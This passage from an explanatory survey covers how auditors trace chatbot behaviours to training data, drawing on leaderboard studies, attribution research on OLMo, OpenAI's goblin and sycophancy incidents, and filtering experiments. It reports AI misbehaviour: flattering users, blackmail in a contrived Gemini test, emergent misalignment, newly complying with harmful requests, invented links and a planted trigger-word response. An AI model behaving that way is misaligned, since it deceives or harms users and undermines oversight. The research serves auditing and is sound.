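| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 100% |
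| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% | 100% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% | 100% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena made two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top of the ranking. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4's as better both times.

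Upsets like these have a large influence because they have a low probability under the fitted model, as do the two secular condolence labels. The search picks them because they are unexpected, so being picked doesn't prove that the voters were careless.

The result also depends on how close the leaders were. If two models meet 10,000 times and one wins 5,001 times, dropping three of its wins reverses the order. Ten million votes with the same margin of two wins would be just as easy to reverse. Huang and colleagues tested this by removing all votes involving the second-placed model, after which changing the leader required dropping 38 votes. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it required dropping 63. Near ties therefore account for much of the fragility, although 63 votes is only about 0.1% of the total.

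Reporting models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, as LMArena does in one of its rankings, helps only a little. Even with ties, removing 29 votes from Chatbot Arena changed the set of models in first place.

Changing the MT-bench ranking took far more removals. Huang and colleagues suggest that its stability may come from its 80 carefully written questions and the expertise of its human judges, most of whom were graduate students. But MT-bench ranks only six models, which probably leaves wider gaps between them, and no experiment separates these explanations. Rankings based on AI judgements were more stable than those based on human judgements on Chatbot Arena, but less stable on MT-bench.

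Deliberate manipulation is a different problem. Some people vote in bad faith to raise or lower a particular model's ranking, and researchers have proposed defences such as authentication and limits on voting.

### From a fragile ranking to a fragile model

Removing two labels can change a ranking without noticeably changing how a chatbot behaves. A ranking turns any difference in scores, however small, into a difference in position, whereas training uses the size of the difference. Suppose removing two labels moves the gap between two responses' reward scores from +0.001 to −0.001. Their order reverses, but with $\beta=0.1$ the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the first response over the second only goes from 1.01 to 0.99, and no user would notice. The exception is a system that generates several responses and shows only the one with the highest score. There, reversing a near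 tie changes which response the user sees, but only between responses that the reward model scores about equally.

Leaderboards and reward models also differ in how a label's effect spreads. A leaderboard vote affects other models' scores only through the chain of matches that connects them, whereas all the labels used to train a reward model affect the same parameters. These shared parameters can dilute a label's effect or carry it to unrelated topics, and the number of votes needed to reverse a leaderboard doesn't predict which will happen.

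Finally, the two votes came from a search for the worst case, and a developer who loses a few labels at random is unlikely to see much change. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97.

But preference datasets don't usually gain or lose labels at random. When a company hires one annotator instead of another, eight labels that all point the same way can arrive together. The condolence gap is well clear of a tie, but it disappears when one person's labels are removed. For an audit of topics with few labels, it therefore makes more sense to estimate each annotator's influence on each topic than to search for the most damaging individual labels. These estimates can rank the annotators, but they may understate a group's effect by half or more, so the auditor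 should retrain without the few ranked highest before drawing any conclusion about the model.

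## Tracing an unwanted behaviour to its training examples

Many audits begin when users or staff complain that a model has started doing something odd. The auditor then has to trace the behaviour back to the training examples, if any, that caused it.

### From a complaint to a list of suspects

Suppose a chatbot starts mentioning God in condolence messages. Messages that are "too religious" are hard to count, so the investigator needs a more precise definition, such as "the message mentions God or prayer although the user did not". Two people, or a person and an AI judge, should mostly agree when they apply it to the same messages.

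The investigator then gives the same prompts to the models from just before and just after preference training, sampling many answers to each prompt because the answers vary. If the share of condolence messages that mention God rises from 1% to 20%, preference training is a likely cause. If the share was already 18% in the earlier model, the cause is probably in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, and there is little point in searching the comparisons. Prompts for birthday cards and farewell speeches would show whether the behaviour is limited to condolences.

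Searching several hundred thousand comparisons requires a target, a numerical description of the behaviour that a program can use to score each one. In the previous section, the target was the loss on a set of test comparisons. A target based on the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as they process text, takes less computation. The program sorts the comparisons by score, and the investigator reads those at the top. Those at the bottom are also worth reading, since they may teach the opposite behaviour.

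Finally, the investigator groups the top comparisons by topic, annotator and source. An annotator who gave 2% of all the labels but 40% of those in the top hundred is overrepresented by a factor of twenty. Some comparisons will rank highest even if nothing in the data caused the behaviour, so the investigator needs to retrain the model to confirm that the ones identified are responsible.

### Harmful requests and OLMo 2

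Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri followed this procedure in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. They used OLMo 2, a model from the research institute Ai2, which has published the versions from before and after DPO and the 378,000 comparisons used in that training.

During DPO, OLMo 2 7B began complying with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Its compliance rate on one of these requests rose from 0% to 95%. The effect was even stronger in the 32B version. Nobody had planted the behaviour, which makes this a more realistic test than most. To measure it, Xiao and Aranguri took 120 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 100 answers to each, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each answer was harmful.

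To build the target, they had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 that isolated the change between the two versions. They fed both versions' answers through the earlier version and averaged the activations over each answer. Write $\bar a(x,y)$ for this average when the prompt is $x$ and the answer is $y$. The target is the average difference between the later version's answers and the earlier version's:

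$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{x}\big[\bar a(x,y_{\text{after}})-\bar a(x,y_{\text{before}})\big]$$

Each training comparison gets a similar vector, the difference between its chosen and rejected responses. Its score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

$$d_i=\bar a(x_i,y_c)-\bar a(x_i,y_r),\qquad \text{score}_i=\frac{v^\top d_i}{\|v\|\,\|d_i\|}$$

A score of 1 means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the model changed, 0 means the two directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

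Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to illustrate the score. Suppose the first entry rises with religious language and the second with length, and that the chatbot's condolences became more religious and slightly longer, so that $v=(3,1)$. A comparison whose chosen reply is more religious but the same length has $d=(2,0)$ and scores 0.95. One whose chosen reply is longer but equally religious has $d=(0,2)$ and scores 0.32. If the annotator rejected the more religious reply in the first comparison, $d=(-2,0)$ and the score is −0.95.

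Like gradient similarity, this score ignores how many other comparisons have the same effect on the model, so it does not estimate influence. It also ignores the size of $d_i$, so a pair of nearly identical responses can rank as high as a pair that differs sharply. Its advantage is that it needs no gradients or Hessian.

In the five highest-ranked comparisons, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The lowest-ranked comparisons had the opposite pattern. In one, the chosen response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The dataset therefore contained conflicting examples of when to refuse.

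GPT-4o supplied all the labels, so differences between annotators can't explain this conflict. Ai2 generated responses with a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them. It then used the highest-graded response as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the rest.

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated DPO from the same starting point:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
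|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked comparisons (8% of the data) | 63% |
| Keep those 30,000 but reverse their labels | 78% |
| Remove every comparison with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

They compared their activation ranking with random removal and with two other rankings. In one, GPT-5-mini rated how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The other used LESS, a gradient-based method that they adapted to DPO. The activation ranking did best when they removed 30,000 comparisons, but both other rankings did better when they removed the smallest number they tried. An auditor who wants a short list of the comparisons responsible might therefore do better with an AI judge.

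The activation ranking took about 12 hours on one high-end chip and cost roughly $30, compared with about $320 for LESS and about $500 for GPT-5-mini. These figures leave out the cost of building the target. To build it, both versions of OLMo 2 answered two variants of each of the 8,000 requests 100 times, and GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers. The scoring alone would cost about $2,100 at the same price per response as the GPT-5-mini ranking. LESS also relied on this preparation, since it used the same 150 requests. The GPT-5-mini ranking did not, so it may have been the cheapest of the three for a single behaviour.

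Removing comparisons or reversing their labels had the side effect of making the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Reversing labels also slightly lowered its maths scores. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the success of reversal means the data contained systematically mislabelled pairs. Some labels surely were mistakes, but others may have been correct, since plenty of people would want a chatbot to write the mocking poem, and reversing correct labels would also have made the model refuse more.

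These results show that preference data caused much of the change, although removing the 30,000 comparisons left more than a third of the behaviour in place. The comparisons shared a type of request and response, so the cause was concentrated in one kind of example but spread across many labels.

The cause may also have been concentrated in the models that wrote the responses. Xiao and Aranguri identified the worst four by how much of each model's chosen output appeared in the 3,000 top-ranked comparisons. But removing four models removes a lot of data. If all 20 had contributed equally and at random, about 139,000 comparisons (37%) would have included at least one of the four. Four versions of the ranking also produced four different sets of models, and the 84% appears to be the result for the best set.

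An investigator who doesn't know what to look for can score many ordinary prompts against many training comparisons and group those with similar patterns of scores. When Xiao and Aranguri did this with random samples, one group reflected formatting and another longer greetings. Two groups of prompts were harmful requests that the model had begun to accept. The chosen responses complied in the training data linked to one of these groups and refused in the data linked to the other. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that this method alone would have led them to the specific behaviour they studied.

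An auditor may not have similar success with every behaviour. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, targeted filtering did no better than random removal for most of the broad habits tested, such as bold formatting.

### Targets made of concepts

Influence functions can also trace a behaviour, but when the target is a single answer, they tend to pick out training examples that share its wording or subject. Behaviours such as flattery have no fixed vocabulary, so the examples that taught a model to flatter may differ from the answer in both wording and subject.

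Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer with a concept. Like Xiao and Aranguri, they represent a behaviour as a direction $v$ in the model's activations, which they can find by training a simple classifier to recognise it. The target is how strongly the model's activations point in that direction on a test prompt, $v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})$. Putting this into the influence formula from the previous section gives the estimated effect of removing training example $i$:

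$$\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_i$$

The test prompt still matters, but the exact words of the answer no longer define what the auditor is looking for.

When asked about revenge, a model trained on extreme opinions recommended violence and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, with "evil" as the concept, traced it to groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

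Kowal and colleagues also derive two scores from this formula that take much less compute. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, then do the same with a matrix that links the test prompt to the training example. This leaves only the overlap between $v$ and the direction in which training shifts the activations. They approximate this shift by the difference between the activations for the training answer $y$ and those for the model's own answer $y'$, which gives the projection difference, $v^\top[a(x,y)-a(x,y')]$. Dropping the term for the model's own answer leaves the vector filter, $v^\top a(x,y)$.

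| Method | What it measures | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on a particular answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the concept | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | How much more the training answer expresses the concept than the model's own answer does | 142 |
| Vector filter | How much the training answer expresses the concept | 57 |

The times for the first two methods exclude inverting the Hessian, so the real difference is larger. The vector filter gives an evil answer in the training data a high score even if the model already gives evil answers to that prompt and would learn little from another. Xiao and Aranguri's ranking resembles the projection difference, but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own answer.

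The researchers tested the methods on four supervised datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty maths, depending on the dataset. Training on narrow data like this can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained the model and had an AI judge rate how evil it had become, from 0 to 100.

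Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. On insecure code, training on the full dataset produced a score of about 1, while training on a small, highly ranked subset produced around 10, apparently because the harmless half of the data had weakened the effect. The methods that need less compute worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with extreme opinions. The vector filter sometimes failed to find any harmful examples in the faulty maths data, which has little in common with test questions about revenge. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient-based methods when the training data and test questions are very different.

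They also tried the methods on OASST1, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote for an open assistant. Training on all the English conversations raised the score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of that improvement may come from using less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data, and all the evil scores are near the bottom of a 100-point scale. The experiments used supervised examples, so they don't show how well the gradient-based version works on preference comparisons.

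### Reading the data before training

The methods so far start from a behaviour that someone has noticed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire instead tried to predict what a model would learn from a preference dataset before training it. Goodfire calls this approach predictive data debugging. They analysed 259,842 comparisons from Dolci, the open dataset that Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

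The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data. This one summarises the model's own activations, so its features describe distinctions the model already makes. They combined features that tend to be active together into 814 concepts. Separately, they sorted the comparisons into 512 groups by the concepts that appeared in either response. They ignored which response had won, because using that to form the groups would have built in the differences they wanted to test for.

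For each comparison, every feature in a concept counts +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values, $u$, shows which response expresses the concept more. The audit then compares the average of $u$ for concept $m$ inside group $k$ with its average over the other comparisons:

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\bar u^{\,\text{in}}_{k,m}-\bar u^{\,\text{out}}_{k,m}$$

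If ten features make up the concept of refusing, and in one comparison four of them are active only in the rejected response and one only in the chosen response, then $u=-0.3$. If $u$ averages −0.3 in a group about harmful requests and −0.05 elsewhere, then $\Delta=-0.25$, and the auditor would predict that training will weaken refusals of such requests. The auditor subtracts the outside average because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset, and longer responses activate more features of every kind.

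The 512 groups and 814 concepts form 416,768 combinations, so many will look interesting by chance. The researchers discard very small concepts and keep a combination only if $\Delta$ has the same sign in both halves of the data. Pure noise would pass this sign check half the time, so they also rank combinations by the smaller of the two halves' effects, which is a stricter test.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO and measured how much each concept changed in its answers. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual ones ($R^2=0.9$). Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary for a wider audience, highlights this figure. It applies to concepts across the whole dataset, and the researchers tested the model on prompts from Dolci itself.

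A second version of the audit groups comparisons by prompt type, and its predictions were less accurate ($R^2=0.58$). Many of these prompt types each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 comparisons. Bhalla and colleagues explain that so few comparisons may not change the model noticeably. If they are right, this is evidence against the idea that a few labels usually determine behaviour where data are thin.

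The audit found some narrow behaviours that grew stronger after DPO. The model began to praise users who sent it pseudo-profound theories about physics, although its sycophancy on general tests barely changed. When people asked for resources on sensitive topics, it added many more links, almost all of them invented. It also became more willing to write a kind of fan fiction that researchers would be unlikely to think of testing for, in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish.

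The fish stories also show how a trace can lead to the wrong examples. In the comparisons, the chosen response contained the scene and the rejected one was a refusal, so these labels looked like the cause. But when Bhalla and colleagues removed these comparisons and trained again, the model still became somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. The model had probably learned the genre there, and other comparisons that rewarded creative writing may have been enough to make it more willing to write these stories.

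It is quite possible that no person or model judged the fish stories to be the better responses. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Dolci combines pairs labelled by a GPT judge with pairs from a large and a small model, in which the large model's response is automatically labelled as preferred. If the large model wrote a fish story and the small one declined, the story would have been labelled as preferred without anyone reading it.

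The researchers also predicted from the audit that the models would become less safe. After DPO on Dolci, models refused fewer harmful requests, and the researchers traced part of the change to comparisons in which the chosen response complied. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO seems to have made them more compliant in general. Ai2 (2026) points out that this kind of investigation requires access to individual comparisons, intermediate models and training recipes, which it publishes but most developers don't.

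As a test with a known answer, the researchers trained a model to mention goblins. They replaced 13,680 comparisons, about 5% of the data, with pairs in which the chosen response mentioned goblins in its explanation and the rejected one didn't. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to standard benchmark questions. Several changes to training greatly reduced these mentions.

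The comparisons didn't achieve this alone. Bhalla and colleagues had also rewritten 87,000 supervised examples to include goblins, because it is hard to use DPO to teach a model a habit it almost never shows beforehand. They built their goblin detector from separate examples written for the purpose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that they could suppress a habit they already knew about, but weaker evidence that they would have discovered it through the audit.

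### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

The planted goblins allude to a real incident. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare enough that this didn't seem alarming. Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI investigated again and published the results in *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026).

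The first useful clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, which came with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

A playful instruction could account for some of this, so OpenAI also examined the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had produced during reinforcement learning with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. If the words had made no difference to the reward, the figure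 should have been around 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference could be due to chance.

The developers had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as mentions rose during training with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The habit could spread because the model uses the same parameters with and without those instructions.

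Reusing the model's outputs probably made the problem worse. Developers often select good answers from one model and use them as supervised examples for later training. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more, and its answers then provide more such examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

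The cause was a narrow reward signal, not a few human labels. An audit that counted annotators or looked for influential comparisons could have missed it. The incident does support the related idea that training aimed at a small part of a model's use can change its behaviour everywhere. It also suggests that when several rewards guide training, the procedure should include comparing how each one scores answers with and without the behaviour.

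The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI didn't report training two otherwise identical models with and without the Nerdy reward. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 then fell, but this mainly confirms that most of them had been in Nerdy responses. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI instructed the model in Codex not to mention creatures.

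### The sycophantic update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update with a more serious fault. The update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 and made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

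OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

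Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that seem harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below an honest one on the main reward, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points in favour of flattery. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.6 points, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, so training starts to push the model towards it.

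The tests before release didn't catch the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the quantitative results. User approval was poor evidence because a model that flatters people will tend to get good ratings from them. The new reward also relied on user approval, so the trial was unlikely to expose a fault in it.

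This incident doesn't fit the pattern of a few labels deciding behaviour where data is sparse either. Thumbs-up ratings come from ordinary use of a very popular product, and OpenAI attributed the problem to the weight that training gave them relative to other signals. A small number of users could still have supplied a large share of the ratings, but OpenAI gave no figures on who had submitted them. It also described its explanation as an early assessment, and it didn't report testing whether removing only the feedback reward would stop the flattery.

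## Confirming a suspected cause by retraining

An attribution score predicts how a model would change if a developer retrained it without certain examples, so the developer can test the prediction by doing that. The prediction can be wrong because the method approximates badly, as when summed influence estimates miss half of a group's effect. The method may also have ranked the examples by something unrelated to the behaviour, such as their length. Sometimes the flagged examples do teach the behaviour, but thousands of others teach it too, so removing only the flagged ones changes nothing.

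### The test and its controls

Suppose a chatbot mentions God in 20% of its condolence messages, and an attribution method flags 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons it was trained on as the suspected cause. The investigator trains the model three times from the same starting point, once on all the data, once without the flagged comparisons, and once without 10,000 random comparisons. The third run is needed because removing any data usually means less training, which leaves the model closer to its starting point and weakens many of the habits that training introduced. If the rate falls to 15% without the flagged comparisons and to 16% without the random ones, removing the flagged comparisons has about the same effect as removing random ones.

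One run of each kind isn't enough. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different behaviour. If the investigator uses $S$ seeds for each version of the data and samples $m$ answers from every model, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}\Big(\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\Big)}$$

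Here $p$ is the rate of the behaviour and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is how much that rate typically varies between seeds. With a rate of 20%, a variation of 5 percentage points and 1,000 answers per model, the standard error is 7.3 points with one seed, 4.2 with three and 2.3 with ten. Sampling 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 would barely reduce the standard error, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the seeds.

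The investigator also has to check the model's other abilities. A model that can no longer write a coherent message won't mention God either.

Topics with few labels need a different control. In the earlier condolence example, one annotator gave eight of the twelve labels. Eight random comparisons from the whole dataset would almost never include a condolence message, so removing them would be a poor control. Removing eight random labels from the twelve doesn't work either, since at least four of them would belong to the same annotator. It would be better to keep that annotator's eight pairs and have other people relabel them. If the retrained model stops favouring religious messages, the annotator's taste was the cause. If it doesn't, other annotators would have produced the same behaviour.

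### Seven habits and four ways of filtering

Rosser and Lee ran the removal test on seven chatbot behaviours in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They started with OLMo 3 7B after midtraining, a stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 supervised examples, a 1% sample of the data Ai2 had used. Each example has a single answer to imitate, without the rejected alternative that a preference comparison includes.

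The habits were using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Four kinds of method ranked the examples for each habit: an AI judge that read them, a probe, a comparison of activations like Xiao and Aranguri's, and an influence function called EK-FAC. The researchers removed the top 10% of the ranking and retrained, then did the same with the top 25% in a second round.

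For most habits, no method of choosing which examples to remove worked reliably better than removing examples at random. The exception was refusal, which became less common. Only about 50 examples, fewer than 0.2% of the total, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings". Yet after the researchers removed the 2,500 top-ranked examples and retrained the model, it told users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

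One other apparent success came from fine-tuning that had gone badly. Filtering with the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model scored like the original midtrained model on every other habit too. Checking a model's other abilities can reveal this kind of mistake.

To test whether their methods worked, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on the mixture made the model malicious on other subjects. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

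| Method | Risky examples removed | Malicious answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The methods can evidently find a large block of harmful data from a single source. But this test was much easier than the main experiment, because half the data was harmful and the researchers removed half the data. Finding more of the harmful examples also doesn't guarantee a better result. In the table, EK-FAC removed more of them than the activation method, but the model retrained after EK-FAC filtering gave twice as many malicious answers.

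A second experiment helps explain the failures. Rosser and Lee trained the midtrained model on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the habits appeared anyway, although bold text and validating feelings were weaker. Refusal was the only habit that didn't increase at all. When they added to the coding problems the examples they had flagged for refusal, the model began refusing again.

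They suspect that the midtrained model had already learned to imitate an assistant with most of these habits, and that almost any chat training brings this character out. In support, they found that starting the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," was enough to produce some of the habits at the same level as in the fine-tuned model.

### Objections to the filtering study

One reader of the study thought its title misleading because it refers to data filtering in general, and the authors agreed that their results don't apply to pretraining. Filtering pretraining data can work well. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing individual tokens from pretraining data made models with 1.8 billion parameters 7,000 times less efficient at learning an unwanted subject, and the effect grew with scale. But that experiment removed knowledge of a subject, which may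 be easier to find in data than a manner of speaking.

Kyle O'Brien of the safety lab Geodesic Research pointed out that much of OLMo's midtraining data resembles its supervised fine-tuning data, so removing an example from fine-tuning may leave many similar ones in midtraining. Rosser and Lee had partly tested this by retraining from the model before midtraining, which took four times as much training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for the behaviour of validating feelings, so the overlap probably explains some of filtering's earlier failure.

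Another reply disputed the result on bold text. Rosser and Lee had stripped the bold markers from the training data and found that the model used bold in just as many answers. The commenter ran a quick replication with the help of an AI model and found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce its use. In the replication, the model already used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original study. The commenter warned that the replication could be subtly wrong, but the bold result is less secure than the others.

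It is also unclear how far the study applies to preference data. A comparison can directly lower the probability of a habit by rejecting a response that shows it, which no supervised example can do. Filtering comparisons reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2, but harmful compliance is the opposite of refusal, which was the only habit that filtering reduced in the study.

### Replacing answers instead of removing them

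If a behaviour persists after retraining without the suspected examples, those examples may still have contributed to it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) describes examples that cause a behaviour when present, even though removing them doesn't stop it.

The researchers studied three odd behaviours of Gemini models: expressing negative emotion when a user keeps telling them they are wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing in a highly contrived test. They took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's supervised data and fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini model on answers from different sources. The source made little difference to negative emotion, which the researchers did not pursue further. But the blackmail and the doubts about the date appeared when the answers came from another Gemini model, and not when they came from OLMo's own data.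 The prompts were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference.

To find the answers responsible for the doubts about the date, the researchers identified 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers on these prompts and OLMo's on all the others produced the doubts. Using OLMo's answers on these prompts and Gemini's on the others prevented them. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and used Gemini's answers on the rest, the doubts remained almost as strong. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role play.

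Dropping the prompts leaves the model with no examples of how to treat dates, so it generalizes from the rest of Gemini's answers. Replacing the answers gives it examples of treating dates differently. For preference data, the equivalent is to reverse or replace labels instead of deleting them, and reversal also had a larger effect than deletion in OLMo 2. An investigator who only tries deletion could wrongly rule out the examples that caused the behaviour.

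Small groups of answers sometimes had wide effects. For example, using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts where one of the models had refused a request increased blackmail. But nearly every group of Gemini answers the researchers added had some effect on blackmail, and the blackmail scores were noisy, so those 89 may not be special.

### A behaviour with a known cause

The risky financial advice in the filtering study was a known cause, but it made up half the data. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a much rarer cause and tested whether attribution could find it. The paper also introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for repeating the test with other methods.

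Nautiyal used reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each step, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The planted behaviour was to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples first weakly introduced this association. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, half of the answers were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A method should find the answers that received the bonus.

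The methods ranked training steps by how well their gradients matched the behaviour. As a control, Nautiyal also ranked the steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour. The table shows what share of the top-ranked answers had received the bonus.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
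| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

When all four answers to a prompt earn the same score, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The bonus made the scores differ, so the steps that contained it had larger gradients, and any ranking that favours large gradients will find them. Without the control, a method that did more than four times better than chance would therefore look more impressive than it was. Among the early steps in which the model learned something, no method was more than about three percentage points from chance. This was partly inevitable, because all the answers in a step shared one gradient.

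Nautiyal therefore also calculated a separate gradient for each answer, using new answers from a saved copy of the model, and corrected for each answer's fluency. The results now depended on the seed. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the behaviour | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

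A researcher who had run only seed 1 would have concluded that the method worked. But with a fresh batch of answers from the same model, the result fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The strength of the behaviour also varied between the three models, which gave the planted response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts despite identical settings.

The planted behaviour did have a removable cause, although the attribution methods could not reliably find it. In an earlier, very similar setup where the bonus applied throughout training, Nautiyal retrained the model without the answers that had received the bonus. The rate of the planted response fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers at random changed nothing on any seed. With only 20 test prompts, a fall of 15 points is three prompts, but the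 total fall across the three seeds was 16 out of 60.

On seed 0, the model still gave the planted response 65% of the time after the removal. The ten supervised examples, repeated over 200 training steps, were enough to cause this because nothing else in the data showed how to respond to "frobnitz". This supports the idea that a few examples can decide behaviour where data are sparse, though a nonsense word is an extreme case.

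Nautiyal also made a mistake that other auditors could easily repeat. An early version of the code kept only the first 65,536 numbers in each gradient. These covered about 43 entries of the model's vocabulary, and neither nonsense word was among them. The code still produced rankings, but they couldn't have contained any information about the behaviour.

Attribution can be useful without passing this test. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) discarded answers whose gradients opposed those of good worked solutions, and gave more weight to the most helpful of the rest. Across five models, the share of exactly correct answers on a set of school maths problems was 6 to 13 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. But improving a model's reasoning doesn't require identifying which answers caused a particular habit.

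### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, provide the clearest evidence of a behaviour that was not caused by a small set of comparisons. They asked models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then objected with remarks such as "That's wrong! Try again." They counted changing a correct answer as sycophancy. OLMo 3 7B changed its correct answers 12.5% of the time before DPO and 31.6% afterwards.

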